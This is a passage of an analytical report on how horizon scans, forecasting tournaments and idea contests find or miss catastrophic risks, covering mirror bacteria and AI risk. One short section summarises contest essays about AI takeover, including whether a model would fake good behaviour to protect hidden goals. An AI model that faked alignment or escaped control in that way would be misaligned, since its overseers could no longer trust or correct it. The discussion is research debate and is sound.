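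### What horizon scans catch

The best evidence on whether scans work comes from conservation. William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist who took part in both bioengineering scans, has helped to run a conservation scan every year since 2009. *Ten Years On* reviewed the 15 topics from the first global conservation scan a decade later. Five had become widely prominent, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had produced moderate effects, one had produced a low effect, and three had not emerged. According to Kemp and colleagues, these scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them.

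Eleven useful topics out of 15 is a good record for a ten-year forecast, and the scan is also cheap. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), on The Applied Ecologist's Blog, gives its annual budget as £9,000, often not all spent, although that presumably excludes most of the value of the experts' time. In the same post, the scan's organisers say the most successful issues are specific ones, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic.

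But the review only counts how many of the listed topics came to matter. To find out how often the scans missed something important, someone would have to list the important developments in conservation since 2009 without looking at the scans, then check which ones the scans had included.

Hulme's review of research on invasive species, *Trouble on the horizon* (2024), comes closer. It examines how experts try to predict which foreign plants and animals will become pests. Many teams start from databases of species that have already invaded somewhere and score the most likely candidates. More than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had never before established themselves outside their home range, so these teams could not have found them. Hulme adds that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, share this weakness because somebody has to name an event before anyone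 can bet on it.

Hulme complains that most of the "emerging" issues horizon scans have identified in this field were already well known in current research, even though scans don't depend on a database and so should do better. The 69% figure from the 2020 bioengineering scan is consistent with this.

A recent scan included mirror biology, but only after others had publicly warned about it. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues (2026) report that a panel of 26 people cut 96 issues to 35 and then to 15, one of which was the unknown effects of mirror biomolecules. The subject had appeared in *Science* a year earlier, though the scan may help conservationists who had not heard of it.

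### Missing branches on a fault tree

A 1978 experiment helps explain why experts can review a list of dangers without noticing that something is missing. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The failure was a car that wouldn't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

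Other people saw a tree with three of the branches cut off. If they had noticed, they would have moved the missing share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Who | Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
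| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the total share that people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". The students in the second row should have raised their figure sixfold but did not double it. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see.

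Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive as the students, but their figures show that the mechanics did a little better than that. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students. There were only 29 mechanics in the two groups, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased and still did not fully adjust.

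In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely, so a short list of risks may make the whole danger look smaller. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of the original paper, reports that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. An organisation could therefore come to worry more about a risk just because it had subdivided it. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard had a row for unknown unknowns, similar to "all other problems", and the sample rating in that row was "low".

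The experiment is more about forgetting than failing to imagine, since every mechanic knows that ignitions fail. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations and concluded that the main problem is that people rely on what comes easily to mind. The people looking at the pruned tree knew the missing causes, but the diagram didn't remind them.

The IDEA protocol guards against this at the start, because each expert writes down issues before seeing anyone else's. It offers less protection later. Once the 83 issues were on the score sheet, the experts ranked them, and the procedure had no step for asking what a different group of 38 people would have added.

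### How scientists came to see the danger of mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. Chemists can make some of these molecules in the opposite form and hope to use them in medicines. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these opposite forms.

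Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They might all fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. If the bacterium could also find enough food, it might multiply in people, animals, plants and soil with very little to stop it.

For years, enthusiasts had considered the same property an advantage. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) notes that Ed Regis and the Harvard geneticist George Church, in their book *Regenesis*, argued that mirror life would contain itself. In their account, it would not interact with the rest of life, so it could serve as a safe place for experiments, and industry could use it without fear of infection. According to the 2026 paper, this discussion missed that an organism able to reproduce by itself without breaking down is very risky.

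Warnings had also appeared over several decades, but only as passing mentions. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on preventing the misuse of biology, became concerned about mirror bacteria in 2019. From 2022, a growing group of scientists discussed the problem in private and checked the argument with specialists. In December 2024, they published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) and a long technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

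Adamala and colleagues included both Esvelt and Church. By taking part, Church publicly changed his mind about an idea he had helped to popularise. According to Stanford University (2024), the group covered immunology, ecology, evolutionary biology, planetary science, biosecurity, policy and synthetic biology. It needed that range because a synthetic biologist would know that mirror life might one day be possible but not how an immune system would respond to it, and an immunologist who could predict the response might never have heard of mirror life.

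The response was quick. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, a paper on detecting mirror organisms, lists some of what followed. The UK government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025. That month the US Congressional Research Service published a briefing by Todd Kuiken, who had taken part in both bioengineering scans. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations that September, and scientists held meetings on the subject in Paris and Manchester.

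Mirror bacteria do well on the five-part test for a new risk category. They were new to the scans' final lists, the possible harm is enormous, and governments took up the issue within weeks. They also appear to need their own test, because the UK meeting recorded a need for new ways to screen for mirror life. People still argue about the remaining part, plausibility.

### What scientists still disagree about

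There is broad agreement that nobody should make a mirror organism now. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38 authors, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes him but adds that preventing it is harder than one might think. Mirror molecules have legitimate uses, so somebody has to decide when research on them comes too close to building an organism.

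Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, applied a framework they had developed for risky experiments on infectious agents. They concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing, but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists pushing to ban research on mirror life or at least restrict it heavily.

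Others give more weight to the research's potential benefits. At a Japanese symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026), one speaker outlined the advantages of synthesising mirror life, including new drugs and materials, and presented estimates of their economic value. The programme also covered risks and regulation, so the debate was about how to weigh these benefits against dangers that nobody there denied.

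The hardest disagreement to settle is over how likely the worst outcome is. According to the notes of the UK meeting, "we won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". A prototype would supply the missing evidence, as prototypes were meant to do in DARPA's Improv programme, but here the prototype is itself the danger people fear. Scientists can test parts of the argument, such as how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. They have to infer the rest from what they know about ordinary bacteria, and careful people can reach different probabilities that way.

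### Whether the scans missed it

People had mentioned the danger of mirror bacteria in print long before either scan, so of the three ways to miss a risk, "unimagined" clearly doesn't apply. For most biosecurity specialists the danger was unlisted, meaning that a few people knew of it but nobody had it on a list.

The scans came close to identifying the risk of mirror bacteria more than once. One entry on the 2017 list was about microbes with an altered genetic code, which natural viruses have trouble infecting. Wintle and colleagues welcomed this as a way of protecting industrial microbes, but warned that it might create "invulnerable microbes that could grow unchecked" in nature. The argument about mirror bacteria is very nearly the same. In July 2019, a separate group met in Cambridge to choose research questions for British biosecurity. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) report in *80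 questions for UK biological security* that 41 experts, after consulting 168 others, drew up 450 questions and kept 80. The second of these is about the challenges and opportunities that new genetic codes pose, and a thorough answer could easily have led to mirror organisms.

Wintle and colleagues also excluded the wider subject from the 2017 scan. They list xenobiology, the attempt to build life with a chemistry unlike nature's, among the topics they left out as too improbable, too scientifically challenging or too far off. Mirror organisms are usually counted as part of xenobiology, so to that extent they ignored the risk, although they were open about doing so. They wrote that such topics can make good horizon-scanning issues for the same reasons they had excluded them, and suggested a separate process to deal with them.

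Only 20 of the 83 issues in the 2020 scan reached the final list, so the list omits most of what the experts had thought of. Kemp and colleagues published the score sheets for all 83, which is good practice because outsiders who see only a final list can't tell whether the group never thought of an idea or considered it and dropped it. The group needs new members in the first case and different scoring rules in the second.

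New members would probably have helped here. None of the 38 people who signed the warning co-wrote either scan. The scans' participants came from many fields, but the warning relied heavily on immunology and ecology. The 2017 participants knew more about engineering organisms than about what happens inside an infected animal.

Time was just as important. The Cambridge workshop took place in October 2019, the same year Esvelt became concerned. If he had attended and proposed mirror bacteria, the group would have discussed them for about ten minutes, whereas the experts who later checked the argument spent roughly two years on it. Ten minutes might have been enough to put the issue on a list, but hardly enough to convince anyone who had always thought mirror life was safe.

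### Whether a contest would have helped

If a foundation had held an open contest for missing biological risks in 2015, somebody might well have entered mirror bacteria, because the organisms had appeared in a popular book and the argument against them fits on one page. A contest could therefore have collected the idea several years before Esvelt's concern. Esvelt did not need a prize, since he had the standing and contacts to get other scientists to listen. A student with the same idea in 2015 would have had neither, and an open contest might have been the only way to get scientists to listen.

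The judges would have been the weak point. They would have had a page from an unknown person about an organism that didn't exist and a technology that was decades away. OpenAI's judges rewarded proofs of concept, which an entry on mirror bacteria could not have provided. The experts in the 2017 scan dropped the whole subject for being too far off, and they were more patient with speculation than most judges would be. Harvard's contest gave some reason to suspect that reviewers mark down the most unfamiliar ideas. A panel in 2015 would quite likely have given the prize to something more immediate, such as gene drives.

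The idea that mirror bacteria could be dangerous had been around for decades, but it lacked people from half a dozen fields willing to find out whether it was true. A winning contest entry would still have needed that work, which a prize for the best idea doesn't pay for. Staged funding like DARPA's would have suited it better, with a small grant for one immunologist and one ecologist to look for a flaw in the argument, and more money if they couldn't find one.

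The organisers would also have had to decide what to do with the entry. Working in private let the scientists check the argument before deciding whether to publish a possible information hazard. Organisers who had promised to publish the best ideas would not have had that choice. The scientists decided that openness was safer, because the organisms are still a long way off and researchers can avoid building them only if they know the danger. Mark Davis, a Stanford immunologist who signed the warning, said that "by thinking about it now, we can prevent that future completely".

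An open contest might work well as the separate process that Wintle and colleagues suggested for improbable and far-off issues. The organisers would have to instruct judges not to mark an entry down for being decades away. They would also need to review rejected entries every few years, because a later panel may find an idea reasonable that an earlier one thought too far-fetched. Xenobiology was judged too improbable for the 2017 scan, and seven years later it was the subject of a warning in *Science*.

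## Forecasting tournaments and an essay contest on AI risk

Scientists who agree that nobody should build mirror bacteria still disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. Forecasting tournaments suit such disagreements. Participants give probabilities for stated questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and a 60% forecast scores 0.16.

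Tournaments are also good at combining opinions. In the largest tournament on threats to humanity, the median forecast beat individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

A forecasting tournament can't give a probability to a danger that nobody has written a question about. Suppose a town asks fifty residents how likely the river is to flood, the bridge to close and the power to fail. One of them knows that the old mine under the school is unstable. Even if the residents forecast all three events perfectly, the town would learn nothing about the mine.

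### How organisers choose the questions

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance in forecasting questions. Organisers can quickly score a question about next year, but it may have little to do with human extinction, and they would have to wait decades to score a question about extinction itself.

Most organisers choose rigour. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly contest with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and asked readers to suggest questions for 2026. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* asks for objective outcomes that people will know by the end of the year. "Will Congress do a good job?" would not qualify, but a question about Congress's approval rating on a given date would. These rules prevent arguments over who won, but they also exclude most unlisted risks, which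 may take years to appear and usually have no agreed measure.

Karger and colleagues propose linking the two kinds of question. A team starts with a distant outcome, such as nuclear war, and looks for earlier events that would change people's minds about it. They score each event with an "evidence ratio", which, leaving out a tiny constant, is:

evidence ratio = (gap between the average forecasts with and without the event) ÷ (average spread of forecasts in the two cases)

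Suppose forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 9% on average if AI passes a certain programming test by 2030, and at 3% if it doesn't, with a spread of 2 percentage points in each case. The ratio is the 6-point difference divided by the 2-point spread, or 3. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would have a ratio of about zero, because the answer wouldn't change anyone's forecast of an AI catastrophe.

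This is a sensible way to choose questions about a known danger, but it is biased against unfamiliar dangers. The calculation needs a final outcome that somebody has already named. It also favours events whose implications people agree on. If someone had asked experts in 2015 what would follow from the first mirror bacterium, their answers might have ranged from nothing to global disaster, and that spread would have lowered the ratio. Karger and colleagues also steer teams away from very improbable events, however informative. They do tell teams to be thorough enough not to miss key pathways, and they have teams predict each other's choices, which may prompt a team to notice a missing branch.

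### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and Tetlock had a chance to try some of these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts over short periods, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how they debated 59 questions in four stages:

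1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. The groups saw each other's forecasts and arguments, and made their final changes.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will answer. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, they also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. None of these rewards were for proposing new questions.

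The experts and superforecasters ended far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 as 20%, and the median superforecaster's as 9%. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 6% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

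Few people changed their minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes one superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, who says the organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions and encouraged them to discuss more. He thought a few central disagreements about AI needed that time. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. A tournament that also asked participants to look for missing risks would need fewer questions.

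The choice of experts may also have narrowed the range of ideas, because people who have read the same arguments may overlook the same dangers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, out of 172 by the institute's count. That count is higher than the original 59 apparently because many questions had several parts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed current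 trends would continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. This is a serious problem for the plan to learn about distant dangers from questions that resolve quickly, because a good short-term record so far gives little reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk. The finding may change after 2030, when many more questions will have resolved.

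The forecasts have still been useful. Clancy, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used them to examine whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that it may also make pandemics easier to engineer. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do, so whether faster science is beneficial overall can depend on which group one believes. The tournament revealed this disagreement about the probability of engineered pandemics, but it did not discover the danger itself.

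### What is left over for unlisted risks

The organisers asked about extinction from any cause as well as from particular causes. If forecasters believed in dangers missing from the list, their total should exceed the sum of the named causes. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
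| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the named causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |
| Remainder | 1.07% | 0.53% |

The remainder is 12% of the total for catastrophe and 53% for extinction. Medians of separate questions don't necessarily add up, so the table doesn't show that superforecasters thought more than half the risk of extinction came from something not on the list.

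Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk at 1%. One attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to engineered pathogens. Two of the three answer zero for each cause, so the median for each cause is zero. Subtracting these medians from the median total leaves a remainder of 1%, even though none of the forecasters believes in an unlisted risk.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. If each forecaster gives 1% to two of three causes and zero to the other, and forecasters differ on which one gets zero, every median can be 1%. The medians then add up to 3%, but each forecaster's own total is only about 2%, so the remainder is negative. This could hide a real belief in some other danger.

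Other features of the tournament make the remainder harder to interpret. Its funders worried about information hazards, so the organisers asked about pathogens causing a catastrophe or extinction only in a survey after the main tournament. The causes also overlap. Several teams suggested that AI might kill people through nuclear or biological weapons, and a forecaster could count such a disaster twice. The table also has no row for climate change caused by humans, so anyone who fears it would add to the remainder, even though it is a known risk.

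The figures are also so small that the wording of the question can change them greatly. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An institute staff member thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that. A remainder of half a percentage point could come from people rounding their total to 1%.

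The subtraction makes even less sense for the experts, because their 3% for extinction from AI comes only from the AI experts, while the 6% comes from the whole group.

A better measure would have each forecaster divide a total among the named causes and "anything else", then take the median of the "anything else" answers. The result would probably still be too low, since the people who saw a pruned fault tree moved too little of the missing branches' share to "all other problems". It would also measure only how strongly people believe that something is missing. To learn what that might be, the organisers would have to ask everyone who gave a large share to "anything else" what they had in mind, which would amount to a small idea contest inside the tournament.

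### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, launched a contest for "novel considerations" that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions. Six essays won a total of $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

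Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the top prizes for an argument based on interest rates. People who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save. If investors expected transformative AI within 30 years, long-term interest rates should therefore have been higher than they were.

Three winners attacked steps in the case for an AI takeover:

- Quintin Pope addressed the fear that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its makers' control, as human abilities outran evolution's. Pope argued that humans leapt ahead because culture let them pass on what they learned, and that AI development has no similar leap waiting to happen.
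- David Wheaton argued that a model would probably understand what its trainers wanted before it acquired long-term goals of its own, so it was unlikely to fake good behaviour in order to protect such goals.
- Michael Cohen argued that an AI trained to imitate people would probably not wipe them out.

The other two recalculated the odds. Zach Freitas-Groff started from how often comparable events had happened. Alex Bates argued that multiplying single best guesses for a chain of steps hides how uncertain each guess is, and that accounting for this uncertainty makes it seem more likely that the risk is low.

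Some of these considerations were new, at least to people who had thought about AI risk mainly in technical terms. The interest-rate essay used evidence from a field that most AI researchers don't follow. But none of the six essays proposed a new risk category. They all concerned the size or timing of a danger that Open Philanthropy was already spending money on, as the funder had requested. Such a contest is better at correcting the priority of known risks that people have ignored or exaggerated than at finding new ones.

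It is hard to tell how much the contest corrected the funder's views. A reader asked how much it had changed them, and Schukraft replied that the essays together had not changed even the judges' views very much. The winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the funder was, but Schukraft thought this unsurprising because the contest was looking for the best challenges to the funder's views. Under the contest rules, an essay could also succeed by clarifying a concept or identifying the point a disagreement depended on, and another reader asked whether any had done so.

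The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and Schukraft could imagine another panel reasonably picking different winners. Harvard's reviewers had disagreed similarly. One critic expected most of the entrants' and judges' effort to be wasted because outsiders couldn't tell which points had persuaded the judges. Another was upset that the results made it look as if the funder now considered AI less urgent.

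The judges could have answered much of this by recording their probabilities before and after reading each finalist's essay and publishing the changes. The tournament's organisers recorded everyone's forecasts at each stage, so they could report that few people had changed their minds.

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 award for the tournament, 50% more than either top essay received. Schukraft called its results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, though it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. The award suggests that new evidence about what informed people believe can challenge a funder's views more than a new argument can. The superforecasters had spent months hearing the case for worrying about AI, and most were still much less worried than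 Open Philanthropy.

### Searching for new questions

The institute has also tried to improve the questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions and compared these with popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

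Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topic labels in the experts' set of questions, compared with 7% in the platforms' set. Existing questions fully or mostly covered two of 31 suggestions about alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), partly covered 12, mostly missed 12 and entirely missed five. Only one team member made these ratings, so they are rough, but they suggest that experts had noticed things a large crowd of forecasters had not asked about. An open platform can miss topics too, because people write the questions they find interesting.

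Seven or eight superforecasters then judged how informative some of the questions would be. For events by 2030, the experts' questions were on average nine times as informative as the platforms'. But the interviewers had asked only for events that the expert thought at least 10% likely, and every event had to relate to extinction from AI. The method therefore found new warning signs for a known danger, and it required 24 interviews and a lot of question-writing.

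Prizes are a cheaper way to get questions, but there is little evidence that they have produced new subjects. For its 2026 contest, Astral Codex Ten paid ten readers a total of $3,000 for the best suggestions, compared with $10,000 for the best forecasts. The resulting questions cover US politics, AI, international affairs and culture, according to its *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. The previous year's questions covered US politics, international events, AI "and more".

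AI models can now write good questions in bulk. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and asked them to research possible questions online. The agents wrote 14,073 questions. Other agents checked each question's quality and clarity, and whether software could establish its answer. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained. Based on a sample, about 4% of these would need to be cancelled, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus.

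The questions covered 12 topics, including court cases, financial markets, hurricanes, space launches and the war in Gaza. All were due to resolve by the end of 2025, within three months of being written. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology. They used source texts partly because models tended to produce similar ideas without them.

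Other systems also depend on news. The one in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) writes up to three questions from each article. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says this approach covers a much wider range of topics than prediction markets do, but warns that it favours things that happen. A danger that has never happened and that no journalist has mentioned is unlikely to appear in either system's questions.

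Bosse and colleagues' system can start from any text, so an organiser could give it contest entries instead of news. The software would turn each proposed danger into questions, and forecasters could say which ones deserved attention. The organiser would first have to relax the system's checks, because it keeps only questions it rates as very certain to be resolvable, and would probably discard the strangest entries first.

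## Which rewards and rules produce different ideas instead of repeated ones

An organiser can relax its checks to let strange entries through, but that helps only if people submit them, and most entrants have sensible reasons to submit familiar ideas. In OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge, roughly 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, although they were competing with each other and had no way to agree on a subject.

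### Why entrants crowd together

Examples in the prompt are the most obvious cause of repeated ideas. Entrants read an example as a hint about what the organiser wants, and a variation on it is easier to think of than a new idea. OpenAI's only example was about persuasion, whereas DARPA deliberately gave none for Improv.

Judging also pushes entrants toward the same ideas. Someone with both a familiar idea and a strange one will usually enter whichever seems more likely to convince the judges, and Harvard's diabetes contest gave some reason to suspect that experts mark down the most unfamiliar proposals. People may therefore hold back their stranger ideas. The organisers of the 2020 bioengineering scan got more speculative issues by asking two participants for them.

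Entrants also try to guess which danger will win. If they all follow the same news, most will pick the same one and compete with each other. They might do better with a less obvious choice, but they can't tell how many others will try that too.

### How often large sets of ideas repeat

Ideas can share a theme without being the same. Kornish and Ulrich counted the distinct ideas in each of their five sets of student ideas and estimated how many an unlimited number of similar students would eventually produce. They used a looser count, which required 50% of raters to agree that two ideas were identical, and a stricter count, which required 70%.

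| Set | Ideas | Distinct, looser count | Distinct, stricter count | Estimated total (stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 82% | 95% | 2,165 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 87% | 96% | 2,735 |
| Products for students, 2008 | 290 | 87% | 93% | 2,115 |
| Products for students, 2009 | 286 | 81% | 93% | 2,056 |
| Classroom technology | 311 | 69% | 87% | 1,103 |

The classroom set has the most repetition and the smallest estimated total number of distinct ideas. Kornish and Ulrich note that its brief specified both a means (technology) and a place (the college classroom), while the other briefs were more general. An organiser who asks how criminals might misuse a voice model against banks should therefore expect more repetition than one who asks what could go wrong with the model.

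Extra submissions also bring less and less. If *T* ideas are possible and each is equally likely to occur to people, then *n* submissions should contain about this many distinct ideas:

distinct ideas ≈ *T* × (1 − e^(−*n*/*T*))

For classroom technology, the first 311 submissions contained 271 distinct ideas. By this formula, which assumes that all ideas are equally likely, another 311 submissions would add only about 204 more. In practice some ideas are more likely than others, but allowing for that raised Kornish and Ulrich's estimates by just 4% to 10%.

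These low rates count repeated ideas, whereas OpenAI's 70% counts entries that share a topic. Faking a politician's voice and running a chatbot that recruits extremists are distinct ideas, but both are about persuasion. A contest's entrants can therefore give the organiser only a handful of risk categories even if they almost never repeat each other's ideas. Kornish and Ulrich's students had also trained in generating ideas, unlike most members of the public.

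### Whether to admit more people

Economists who study contests have often advised organisers to limit the number of competitors, sometimes to two, because each person is less likely to win against more rivals and so has less reason to work hard. Terwiesch and Xu (2008) argued in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* that this advice can fail when the organiser needs only one outstanding answer.

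One model of contests for open-ended problems treats the quality of an entry as the sum of a common baseline, a return on effort, and luck, meaning how well the idea happens to suit the organiser. It assumes that all entrants are equally able, care only about their average winnings, and draw their luck independently.

If effort also brings diminishing returns of a particular form, each person's effort is proportional to (*n* − 1)/*n*², where *n* is the number of entrants. Going from 10 entrants to 100 with the same prize cuts it by 89%. But the best of 100 draws will tend to be luckier than the best of 10. If *θ* measures how strongly effort improves an entry and *μ* how widely luck varies, the quality of the best entry changes by about:

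2.3*μ* − 2.2*θ*

The larger contest therefore produces a better winning entry if luck matters about as much as effort, or more. Under the same assumptions, the organiser should charge no entry fee and give the whole prize to the best entry instead of splitting it between two entries.

This conclusion depends heavily on entrants' luck being independent. A hundred people who send the same idea are in effect one entrant. Terwiesch and Xu also measure quality on a single scale, so two good answers are worth no more to the organiser if they are different. They find that an organiser who cares enough about the average entry may do better to limit the number of entrants. The organiser of a risk contest has some reason to care about the average, because an expert has to read every entry.

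*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested the trade-off on 9,661 small contests at TopCoder, where programmers compete to solve set problems. TopCoder divided entrants into virtual rooms, nearly always of 15 to 20 people, and gave several rooms the same problem. Room sizes varied partly because some people signed up but never appeared, so comparing rooms with the same problem gives a fairly clean estimate of the effect of one more rival.

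| Effect of one more rival | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 points | −0.9 (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| Problems from one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems that combine fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283 points, so these effects are modest. Boudreau and colleagues treat problems that combine fields, such as geometry and graph theory, as more uncertain because no standard method solves them. A participant wrote of one hard problem that "almost everybody solved it differently".

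Looking for a danger that nobody has named is highly uncertain, so these results favour open entry. However, TopCoder's contests differed from a risk contest because software could test whether a solution worked. The researchers also measured how good the solutions were, but not how much they differed, and a comparison of 15 rivals with 20 can't show what happens with 2,000.

### Why a single prize draws people to the middle

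In Erat and Krishnan's model (*Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces*, 2012), entrants cluster in particular regions of the possible solutions, and the breadth of the search grows only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 entrants to 1,000 therefore adds only as much breadth as going from 10 to 100.

*Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler, 2019) shows how a prize can cause this clustering. In its model, two entrants each choose an approach, represented as a point on a line from 0 to 1. Every approach costs the same. The best approach is somewhere on the line, but nobody knows where, and an entry is better the closer it is to that point.

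Suppose the best approach is equally likely to be anywhere on a line from 0 to 1. Entrants at 0.25 and 0.75 would serve the organiser well, because the closer one would miss by only 0.125 on average. But if the entrant at 0.75 moves to 0.5, that entrant is closer to every point above 0.375 and wins 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The other entrant has the same reason to move. Both end up at 0.5, each still wins half the time, and the average miss has doubled to 0.25.

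A fixed prize therefore produces no variety in this model. Letina and Schmutzler propose a "bonus tournament" with two prices. After everyone sees how good the entries are, each entrant asks for either the low price or the high one, and the organiser buys the entry that offers more value after subtracting its price. If the prices are $20,000 and $50,000 and a rival asks for the low one, an entrant can get the high one only if their entry is worth at least $30,000 more than the rival's. Similar approaches produce entries of similar quality, so entrants can hope for such a lead only by trying something different. The gap between the two prices determines how different their approaches are.

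Like the bonus tournament, Beat the Machine paid for what an entry added, giving workers more for errors that the classifier made with more confidence. But the bonus tournament requires everyone to see the quality of the entries soon after the deadline, and a warning about a future catastrophe may take decades to prove right or wrong. The organiser of a risk contest would therefore have to rely on judges' estimates of how much each entry adds beyond the list of known risks and the most similar rival entry.

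Real entrants also know different things. *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers* (Protopappas and Rietzke, 2025) models two entrants with different specialities, each of whom finds an approach more expensive the further it is from their own. In this model, a fixed prize can produce variety. It can produce the ideal amount if the specialities are different enough and neither entrant has an advantage.

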